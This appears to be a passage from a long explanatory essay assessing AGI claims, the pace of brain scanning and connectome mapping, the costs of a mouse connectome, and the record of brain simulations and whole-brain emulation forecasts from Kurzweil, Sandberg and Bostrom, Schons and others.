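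Memory still looks like a missing part, although engineers have found ways round it. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". Their main example is packing weeks of notes into the text a model reads before it answers. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares two runs of GPT-6 Astra, the model that led Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang to announce in September that AGI had arrived. On the third ARC-AGI test, which measures reasoning, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, points out that Astra still lost what it had learned when the run ended, but counts learning within one session as enough for the lowest grade of AGI. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition,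 a system that keeps nothing after a session loses all ten points for memory storage and cannot reach 100.

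## How fast brain scanning and mapping have improved

A designer can learn from test scores which abilities a general intelligence needs, but very little about how a brain produces them. Kurzweil expected brain scanners to reveal how, and he predicted when in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He compared the neuroscience of the time to studying an unfamiliar computer by placing magnetic sensors around its case. Engineers copying a competitor's computer instead attach probes to its circuits and follow the signals. He thought neuroscientists would soon be able to do the same with a brain, because their instruments were improving exponentially.

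### Kurzweil's curves

His main curve was for non-invasive scanners, which work from outside the skull. He wrote that their resolution by volume was doubling about every twelve months, so the smallest block of tissue a scanner could pick out halved in volume each year. He claimed comparable improvement in the speed and cost of scanning. He also said these trends applied to every kind of scanning, including scanning through an opening in a living animal's skull and methods that destroy the brain. AuntMinnie's *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence*, a radiology news report on one of his talks, gives a longer doubling time of 18 months for image reconstruction. He told Computerworld that the amount of data about the brain was also doubling every year.

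Kurzweil expected that in the 2020s billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan neurons from close up. He also predicted that by 2029 a simulation of human intelligence would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. In Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), he said the brain would be reverse-engineered in about two decades, close to the date he had given five years earlier.

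The evidence behind the main curve was thin. The book's listed sources for the chart, *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning*, are an economic history of the CT scanner, the head of a medical technology company, and a paper on very sharp magnetic resonance images of the head. CT scanners use X-rays to show anatomy. A trend toward sharper images of the head does not necessarily mean that researchers are getting better at observing neurons at work.

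If the volume a scanner can resolve halved every year, as the curve predicts, it would shrink about a million-fold in twenty years, and its width a hundredfold. Kurzweil gave the resolution of fMRI in 2005 as one to three millimetres, so by 2025 it should have reached 0.01 to 0.03 millimetres, around the width of a neuron's cell body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, typical studies still use blocks a few millimetres wide. A custom-built scanner reached 0.56 millimetres across the whole brain in 2023, and a more powerful one got slightly below 0.5 in 2024. Going from 1 millimetre to 0.5 cuts the volume eightfold, which is three halvings in nineteen years, while the curve predicts nineteen halvings.

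### What each method can resolve

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre.

| Method | What it detects | Finest detail | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltage on the scalp | About 1 centimetre | 250 to more than 1,000 |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | About 0.5 millimetres at best | About 0.1 |
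| Electrode arrays | Spikes near each electrode | Single neurons | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Calcium imaging | Calcium entering active neurons | 0.5 to 1 micrometre | Typically 1 to 30 |
| Voltage imaging | Voltage across a neuron's membrane | Single neurons | Several hundred |
| Electron microscopy | Structure of dead tissue | A few nanometres | None |
| Expansion microscopy | Structure and chosen proteins in dead tissue | About 20 nanometres | None |

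Stronger magnets make fMRI images sharper, but they cannot speed up the changes in blood oxygen that fMRI measures. The signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so one image of a person listening to a story can reflect more than 20 spoken words. Neighbouring neurons also share a blood supply, so fMRI averages their activity. A cubic millimetre of data covers tens of thousands of cells, and even the best scanners average over hundreds or thousands.

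EEG has the opposite problem. Electrodes on the scalp are fast enough to follow the brain's electrical activity, but they pick up the combined signals of millions of neurons, blurred by the skull and scalp. Signals from deep in the brain mostly fade before they reach the electrodes, and a blink can produce a signal 10 to 100 times as strong as the brain's. Kurzweil's book mentions a project to combine fMRI with MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Combining the two can improve on either method alone, but it cannot distinguish single neurons, because neither method can. Ultrasound can follow blood flow at about a tenth of a millimetre, which is finer than fMRI. But it also depends on blood flow to show brain activity, and bone absorbs so much of the sound that researchers usually replace a piece of skull with a window that lets the sound through.

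Observing single neurons requires opening the skull. An electrode picks up spikes with millisecond precision, but only from cells right beside it. In one study, surgeons inserted Neuropixels, silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites, into the brains of eight patients during operations. They recorded 596 neurons in total, and about 100 at once from the best insertion, over 10 to 20 minutes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Covering a whole human brain this way would take so many needles that they would ruin the tissue.

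Microscopes can record many more cells. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically engineer an animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when it binds calcium, which rushes into a neuron when it fires. They then watch the glow through a window in the skull. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, more than one percent of the animal's brain. But the glow outlasts the spike that caused it, so spikes close together blur into one. The microscope also scans its laser across the neurons in turn, so it collects less light from each neuron when it records more of them. Tissue scatters light too, which limits recordings to a depth of 1.3 millimetres even with the best lasers. The method can't be used in people for now because it requires genetic engineering.

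Voltage imaging detects a neuron's spikes directly. Its indicators are dim because they sit in the thin membrane around the cell instead of filling the inside. They therefore need strong light, which damages the tissue within minutes. Researchers have used voltage imaging to record tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish larvae, which are small and transparent.

No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, spike by spike. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest attempts recorded about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*, a worm with roughly 300, but both used methods too slow to catch every spike. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that the figure for the worm drops below a third when it can crawl freely, because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second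 and no software can keep track of the cells.

### Doubling times for recorded neurons

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected published experiments going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. Stevenson later revised this to 6 years. In 2021 the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, on his blog xcorr, fitted new curves to a larger data set and found faster growth.

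| Estimate | Doubling time in years | Growth over 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 | 6.5-fold |
| Stevenson's revision | 6 | 10-fold |
| Mineault, electrodes, steady growth | 4.5 | 22-fold |
| Mineault, electrodes, accelerating growth | 3.6 in 2021 | 47-fold |
| Mineault, optical imaging | Just under 2 | Over 1,000-fold |
| Kurzweil, non-invasive resolution | 1 | A million-fold |

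Part of the difference comes from statistics. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts and gives every experiment equal weight. Mineault's method gives more weight to the largest counts, which are mostly recent, so it yields a shorter doubling time if growth is speeding up. His accelerating curve gave a doubling time with a narrow margin of error, 3.5 to 3.7 years. But Stevenson got 4.5 to 5.6 years when he reran the analysis with slightly different models, so the choice of curve matters more than that margin suggests. Mineault also warned that new data could change the figure for imaging a lot, and he had to set one parameter by hand before the model would fit.

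Even so, in every version, either imaging is well ahead of electrodes or electrodes are doing better than they were in 2011. Mineault credits the advance in imaging to phone cameras, fibre optics and laser rangefinders, whose makers drove down the price of good light sensors. Neuroscientists got much of their exponential growth from other industries, just as AI researchers benefited from graphics chips.

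Counting neurons leaves out how often an instrument samples each one, so Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the sampling rate. They cap the rate at 200 per second because electrodes sample far faster than neurons fire, and the extra readings add little. On this measure, recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. Kurzweil's yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 130,000 over the same period.

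According to Schons, an electrode experiment in the 1980s might have sampled five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second, whereas optical imaging can now sample a million cells about 20 times a second. Schons calls this a thousandfold gain, but these figures give a 20,000-fold gain. The 2025 report that Schons co-wrote puts the rate for a million cells at 10 times a second or less, which would make the gain at most 10,000-fold. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second in a mouse and about 17 trillion in a person.

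At the recent pace, recordings would reach the number of neurons in a mouse brain in about 25 years and the number in a human brain in about 50. Growth will probably slow long before then, because most of it has come from recording more of the tissue that light can already reach. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record all of a mouse's 70 million neurons at useful speeds, and they think this will never be possible for a human brain.

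### Mapping the wiring

Dead tissue is much easier to work with because it keeps still, technicians can slice it as thin as they need, and the imaging can take years.

Nerve fibres are hard to trace because they are very thin and very long. The thinnest are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers want images in which each point represents a cube 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 20 nanometres, a fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images, and a single tracing mistake can attach it to the wrong cell. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details less than about 250 nanometres apart, so connectome projects have relied on electron microscopes.

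Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, gets around that limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed it in a gel that swells in water, usually to between 4 and 16 times its original width, so that a light microscope can show structures that were previously too small to see. They can also stain chosen proteins, which may provide some of the information about connection strength that electron microscopy leaves out. In 2025, a version called LICONN allowed researchers to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex with a standard microscope. It imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, so doing this in a practical time would require faster optics or many microscopes.

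A team in Cambridge produced the first connectome, of *C. elegans*, in 1986. The work took over ten years because people traced each of the 302 neurons by hand, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. That is a 165-fold fall in about four decades, or a halving about every five years.

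Correcting the computer's tracing takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but can take 40 hours for one of the larger neurons in a mouse's cortex. Schons puts the cost of this proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, so the $100 figure is a poor guide to the cost of mapping mammal brains.

### The maps so far

Brain mapping has advanced furthest in fruit flies. In 2024 a large collaboration published a complete map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of proofreading. The next map, with 166,000 neurons, added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which earlier projects had mapped in separate animals. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes the map as seamless, covering the brain and nerve cord of a single male. Google contributed to the work, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe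 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, biologists can now compare the two sexes directly.

Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it responded to moving scenes and other stimuli, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Using the same brain for both links each neuron's activity to its wiring. They expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Schons estimates that the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

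Maps of mammal brains are far less complete. The largest detailed mouse map, published in 2025 by a consortium called MICrONS, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. Software found some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it, but people had fully proofread only about 1,700 of the neurons. The largest detailed human map, published in 2024 by a team from Harvard and Google, also covers about a cubic millimetre, from tissue that surgeons removed from the temporal lobe of a patient with epilepsy. Its data take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons had been proofread at first release.

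*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) indicates how far brain imaging still has to go. A mouse brain has about 28,600 times the volume of a fly's, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running at current speeds. The uncompressed images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025.

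### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 Wellcome, a British research charity, published an estimate for the whole mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, breaks down the rest. Aligning the images and tracing neurons by computer would cost $400 million a year for two years, and proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. In billions of dollars, the totals are:

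low: 0.2 + 0.8 + 7 = 8.0

high: 0.3 + 0.8 + 21 = 22.1

That comes to between $114 and $316 per neuron, nearly all of it for people correcting the software's mistakes. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that this proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. To finish in 15 years, a project would need more than 6,000 people working full time.

The estimate of a hundred thousand working years could be low, because it allows only about three hours to proofread each of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. The large cortical neurons in the MICrONS sample took about 40 hours each. Most neurons are simpler than those, but nobody has proofread enough of a mouse brain to know the average time.

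Google researchers attacked this step in 2025 with PATHFINDER, an AI system trained on neurons that people had already checked. It proposes many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, and a second model rejects combinations that don't look like real cells. Tested on high-quality electron microscope images, it increased proofreading throughput 84-fold. If that held for the whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $83 million to $250 million, and the totals would become:

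low: 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.08 = 1.08

high: 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.35

An 84-fold improvement in the most expensive step thus cuts the total cost by a factor of only 7 to 16, to between $15 and $19 per neuron. Computing then becomes the largest cost, although it too has probably fallen since 2023. The improvement may also be smaller than 84-fold. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If those are hours of human work, a mouse brain would still need about 3,700 person-years, which is only 27 times less than Wellcome's figure.

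Schons is more optimistic and thinks a mouse connectome is now possible in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere the same essay puts the cost of the first one in "the low hundreds of millions". The $100 million figure also relies on expansion microscopy and on a method E11 Bio is developing, which uses viruses to give each neuron its own combination of proteins. Software could then match two pieces of a neuron by their proteins even after losing track of the fibre between them. But the viruses have to reach nearly every neuron, and one of the better ones, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. No team has used these methods together on a whole mammalian brain. A total near $1 billion therefore seems a safer estimate than $100 million, and even that is about a tenth of what Wellcome expected in 2023.

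### Which of Kurzweil's trends held

Scanning from outside the skull, the trend Kurzweil plotted, improved far more slowly than he claimed. The capillary robots he predicted for the 2020s don't exist yet either, with three years of the decade left. The closest thing is "neural dust", implants that run on ultrasound and transmit measurements of nearby electrical activity. Researchers have tested them in the nerves and muscles of rodents. Designers hope to shrink them to 50 to 100 micrometres, which would still be about ten times too wide for a capillary.

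His predictions about scanning living brains with the skull open were much more accurate. The book describes a camera under development that would eventually record 1,000 neurons at once, up to 0.15 millimetres deep. Microscopes now record a thousand times as many neurons and reach several times as deep. Growth was exponential, as he had said, but each doubling took two years or more instead of one.

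Destructive scanning has come closest to Kurzweil's rate, but only recently, as machine learning quickly reduced the labour of tracing neurons. Image resolution was not the main limit, since electron microscopes could already resolve details smaller than 2 nanometres in 1944. Kurzweil expected brain scans to show engineers how to build AI, but so far AI has “helped people map brains” in this case. In 2018, a person took an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct one fly neuron by hand. By 2021, software did most of the tracing and a person needed 19 minutes to correct the result, a 35-fold gain in three years.

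The fall in mapping costs changed one forecaster's mind. In 2023, Schons thought the idea of running a human brain on a computer was absurd, largely because of Wellcome's estimate. Schons now expects the first human brain emulation in the late 2040s, with a possible delay of 20 to 50 years. That forecast is for copying a brain. A falling price per neuron and a shorter doubling time don't measure progress toward learning the brain's methods and using them to build something else.

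## Brain simulations and what they have reproduced

Copying a brain would let engineers build an AI without knowing what intelligence consists of. Chalmers argued for this in three steps in 2010: the human brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate that machine, and the emulation would be an AI. If all three hold, building AGI is at most as hard as scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. In the condition C ≥ R(K), this route allows K to stay low but makes R high.

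Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, tried to measure this ceiling after a workshop in Oxford. They thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI, because its goal is well defined and AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they had to go. Their central hypothesis was that a modeller needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but does not need to know why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is. They accepted that modellers need some understanding to know which data to collect and how to tell whether the copy works.

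### The 2008 roadmap

The scanning step is the kind of work that connectome projects do on dead tissue. To turn the scan into a model, software also has to identify each cell's type and estimate how strongly each synapse acts. A computer then runs the model along with a simulated body and surroundings, which take relatively little computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a virtual world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what simulating the brain would need.

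Brain emulation depends on what physicists call scale separation, which means that a system can be modeled at one level of detail without tracking the levels below it. A program can emulate an old computer without tracking the currents in its circuits, because the details of those currents don't change the logical operations. Turbulent water has no such level, because small eddies change the large ones. If brains are like turbulence down to the level of molecules, no practical model will be an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which the separation might occur and estimated the processing needs for eight of them.

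| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain | Memory in terabytes | Year $1 million buys the processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044–2087 |
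| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111–2201 |

The earlier year in each range is based on how fast supercomputing had been getting cheaper, and the later year on the slower trend for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion could start 11 to 19 years sooner. Most people at the workshop expected level 4, 5 or 6 to be enough, though two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

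The optimistic trend has already proved wrong for level 4. In 2022, Frontier in Tennessee became the first supercomputer officially to reach 10^18 FLOP/s, and it cost about $600 million.

The roadmap also proposed a good test, which is to train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation still responds as the animal learned to. No emulation of any species has passed this test.

### A hundred billion neurons in 2005

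Simulations had matched the human brain's neuron count before the roadmap appeared. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's account of a simulation he finished on 27 October 2005, which had 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, so the model ran about 4.3 million times slower than a brain. It produced alpha and gamma rhythms, electrical waves that also appear in recordings from people.

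Izhikevich had no computer that could store a quadrillion synapses, so his program recomputed a neuron's connections each time the neuron fired. This only works if the connections never change, so the model could not learn. Its two rhythms also didn't require 100 billion neurons. In 2003 Izhikevich had published a short program that produced both on a desktop computer with 1,000 randomly connected neurons.

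### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne known for his experiments on how the timing of spikes changes synapses, prioritized detail over size. In June 2005 his institute and IBM began the Blue Brain Project, whose first goal was to simulate a single column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons. Each model neuron had realistic branches and ion channels. According to Computerwoche's *Blue brain power*, each of the machine's 8,096 processors would handle between one and ten of these neurons. The same machine could have run 100 million simple ones, so the extra detail reduced the number of neurons it could simulate by a factor of at least a thousand.

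Markram told the magazine that the whole human brain might be simulated within a decade. *Brain simulation* (2009) recounts that his team had a first column running in 2006. In July 2009, news outlets again reported that an artificial brain was ten years away. The team then planned to simulate a rat brain of 100 million cells in 2014 and a human brain by about 2023.

Nobody had measured most of what such models required. In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, Markram argued that general rules about how neurons are built and connected would let modellers fill in the rest. In January 2013 his Human Brain Project became one of two winners of a European Union competition, each promised about €1 billion over ten years. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking its aims and management. After a mediator's report in 2015,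 the project replaced its leadership and concentrated on brain atlases, shared data and software. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and had not simulated a human brain.

Blue Brain's main scientific result was a 2015 model of 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a block of rat cortex of about a third of a cubic millimetre. The team placed synapses by rule wherever simulated branches came close enough, then thinned them to match measured averages. The model reproduced several experiments on living tissue without separate tuning for each, including a switch between synchronised and unsynchronised firing as calcium levels change. This is decent evidence for Markram's rules at the scale of a small patch of cortex. The project later published a model of 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent of a rat's, and closed at the end of 2024. None of its models controlled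 a body, so the project could not compare their behaviour with a rat's.

### The worm

Sceptics about emulation usually bring up *C. elegans*. Forty years after the worm's 1986 connectome, there is still no emulation that the field accepts.

A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the roundworm C. elegans since 2011. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had recorded the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers used measurements from related channels in other animals. Signals in the model run from the neurons to the muscles, but the body sends none back. The simulated worm can crawl but do little else. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model published in 2024, lets the body and surroundings affect the neurons, and its worm zigzags toward a simulated chemical much as real worms do. It cannot learn which smells go with food, as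 real worms can, because its synapses are fixed.

One explanation is that the wiring diagram leaves out much of the signalling. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated individual neurons in living worms with light and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often reached neurons that researchers would not have predicted from the diagram. Worm neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift to cells that have no synapse with the sender, and some of these signals act within seconds. Other researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors.

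In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons defends the field by pointing out that few people have worked on the problem. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors after more than a decade, and it relied on data from other laboratories but could not request the measurements it lacked. The worm is also a difficult animal to start with, because most of its neurons seem to send graded signals instead of spikes and are hard to reach with electrodes. These problems explain some of the delay, but they don't answer the challenge from Randi's result, since flies, mice and people also use neuropeptides.

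A group led by Quilee Simeon trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict roughly the next 20 seconds of neural activity, but they are a simulation rather than an emulation because they ignore the biology altogether.

### The fly

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet its model has done better. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built theirs from the connectome of an adult female, with about 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. The strength of a connection is

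strength = sign × number of synapses × w

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if the first inhibits the second. Software had predicted the sign from the appearance of the synapses, which varies with the transmitter they use. The last term, w, is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team set so that sugar-sensing neurons would properly drive the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

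They then switched on other neurons in the model and noted which ones fired. This identified cells that respond to sugar or water, cells that a fly needs to start feeding, and the small circuit that makes it clean its antennae. The model also predicted how bitter tastes would interfere with sweet ones. The researchers checked predictions by activating or silencing the corresponding cells in real flies, and by their count about nine in ten agreed. This is the strongest result so far for the idea that a brain scan can substitute for understanding how the brain works, because the wiring, a guess about which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a single tuned number were enough to find working circuits.

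Feeding and grooming are relatively easy to simulate, however, because the paths from taste neurons to mouthparts are short and the model only had to predict which cells become active. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, while many real ones fire constantly. It has no neuropeptides, hunger or learning, so it would simulate a well-fed fly and a starving one identically.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company working on emulation, connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a detailed virtual body developed by others. The simulated fly walked to food, groomed and fed. But the brain model only selected and steered these movements, while separately built controllers computed how the legs should move. The video doesn't show how much of the walking comes from the connectome. Researchers have also built a simpler model of the circuits that keep zebrafish larvae steady in a current, and have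 put it into a robot that swims in water.

### Mouse and human scale

No one has mapped all the connections in a mouse brain, so modellers have to infer most of them. The Allen Institute in Seattle has modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. The 52,000 or so neurons in the middle have detailed shapes and ion channels. The modellers adjusted the connections until the simulated neurons fired much like neurons recorded in mice. In November 2025, the institute and Japanese colleagues used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 32 seconds.

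Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the largest simulation based on a particular person, with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain simulated on 14,012 graphics chips. The group used scans of Feng's own brain to set the density of neurons and the broad pattern of connections. Schons reports that simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The group converted the simulated spikes into an fMRI signal, which correlated moderately with Feng's actual scans. This is weak support for the simulation, since scans of the same brain had gone into the model and fMRI cannot check single neurons. In late 2025, in another test of computing capacity, researchers at Jülich in Germany showed that a network as large as the human cortex, with about 20 billion neurons, would fit on Europe's fastest supercomputer.

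| Simulation | Neurons | What it matched in a living animal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm and BAAIWorm | About 300 | Crawling; turning toward a chemical |
| Shiu's fly model, 2024 | 127,000 | Which neurons start feeding and grooming |
| Allen Institute, visual cortex column | 230,000 | Firing patterns recorded in mice |
| Blue Brain, rat cortex | 31,000, later 4.2 million | Firing in small pieces of cortex |
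| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | No behaviour |
| IBM, cat-sized cortex, 2009 | 1 billion | Rhythms and spreading waves |
| K computer, Japan, 2013 | 1.73 billion | Nothing; random connections |
| Fudan, human brain | 86 billion | Moderate correlation with one person's fMRI |
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Alpha and gamma rhythms |

The simulations with a billion or more neurons reproduced, at most, rhythms, waves and a blurred fMRI signal. Berkeley Lab, which took part in the IBM run, said the simulation "exceeds the scale of a cat cortex". Markram called that claim a hoax because IBM had reduced each neuron to a point without branches. On the K computer, 82,944 processors took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. Gizmodo reported that this run was meant to show what the network could handle and did not try to copy real brain activity.

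### Why size proves little

A modeller can add neurons by changing one number in a program, but giving them the right properties is much harder. Schons estimates that one detailed neuron has 50,000 adjustable quantities, which makes 7 billion for a fly and about 4 × 10^15 for a person. Recordings determine only a small share of them, and very different settings can give the same result. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated some 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit from the stomach of a lobster. Hundreds of thousands produced a realistic rhythm, with widely differing synapse strengths. A model with the wrong strengths may therefore match a recording perfectly but fail to predict what happens when the animal learns something, warms up or is given a drug.

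Some of the missing numbers may be visible in a scan. Researchers in Zürich measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same slices with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were stronger. Schons hopes that machine learning can extend this by training on brain tissue with both recordings and connectomes, then predicting activity where researchers have only the connectome. He calls the idea unproven. If it works, it would matter a great deal for large brains, which nobody can record in full.

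Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin are harder to recover, and most models leave them out. They change how whole populations of neurons respond. Their levels vary by the minute, so a scan of a dead brain records their levels at one instant at best.

Even a correct model of a large brain would strain today's hardware, mainly because of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron and its synapses take 15 to 30 kilobytes, so 70 million neurons need 1 to 2 terabytes. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip could do the arithmetic fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model needs four to eight chips that constantly exchange spikes. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. Faster processors alone wouldn't be enough, because traffic between the chips would become the bottleneck, as it did at Fudan.

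### When emulations might arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the roadmap into a forecast. Human emulation arrives when the last of its ingredients does:

T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

He ran 100,000 scenarios. In each, the computer randomly drew a level of detail, usually within one level of 5, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Serious scanning research began within the following thirty years and took about a decade to finish, while the date when the neuroscience was ready varied far more. Among the scenarios that succeeded, half did so before 2064 and only 2.4 percent before 2040. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of them.

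When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, the median date moved only to 2059. But neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, and the share of scenarios that never got enough computing power rose from 20 to 51 percent. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

More recent estimates start with small animals. Schons thinks a faithful emulation of an insect or a larval fish could take three to eight years and about $100 million. His budget has no figure for two things he says it needs, the growth and pruning of connections and the full set of neuromodulators, so the real cost could be far higher. In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave the same range of years for the fly and zebrafish, and "a few decades" for people. The two estimates are hardly independent, since the institute's researcher Anton Arkhipov wrote the 2025 report with Schons. For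 a mouse, Schons's optimistic date is the mid-2030s and his cautious one is 10 to 20 years later. His optimistic date for a human is the late 2040s, almost the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's in 2008, despite the progress in mapping since then.

Given these dates, the ceiling argument is a reason to shorten forecasts that put AGI centuries away, provided that scale separation occurs at a manageable level. But it doesn't help someone who already expects AGI before 2040, because a ceiling that high doesn't show how soon easier routes could succeed.

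In 2026 people working on AI safety argued over whether emulation still deserved investment on those grounds. Its defenders hope that an AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. They can also point out that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so spending on the scale of the AI industry's might achieve it many years sooner. If governments agreed to halt development of more powerful machine-learning systems, emulation could be one of the few routes left.

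The opposing case is that machine learning will almost certainly get to AGI first and that emulations would then be poor competitors. Emulating one person at about human speed would take thousands of chips, which could instead run hundreds of copies of a large language model. Long-term learning is also hard to reproduce. Mapping a brain's synapses destroys the brain, so researchers see each synapse only once and cannot watch it change over days. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might behave like the original for a few minutes and then start to behave differently, somewhat as a person does on drugs or after too little sleep. More funding would help with scanning much sooner than with reproducing long-term learning.

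The critics seem right that AGI will come before human brain emulation, though a fly emulation could still come before AGI if Schons's shorter estimate holds. AGI might then speed up the remaining work by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but it could not skip the laboratory work. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, preparing tissue takes weeks, and a careful team would emulate at least one mouse brain before destroying a human brain to scan it. Even with AGI's help, the first human emulation would probably take a year or more.

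## Whether more brain data brings understanding

Emulation does not require understanding the brain, but Kurzweil wanted that understanding and expected better scanning to provide it. In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this in *MIT Technology Review*, and Kurzweil replied a week later. Allen had founded an institute in Seattle that collects large amounts of brain data, but he doubted that the data would lead to understanding on Kurzweil's schedule.

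### The complexity brake

The singularity is the supposed moment when machines become cleverer than people and the future becomes impossible to predict. Kurzweil expected it in about 2045, but Allen and Greaves disagreed in their essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Programmers could get the software from a detailed science of the brain, by duplicating a brain, or by inventing something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long.

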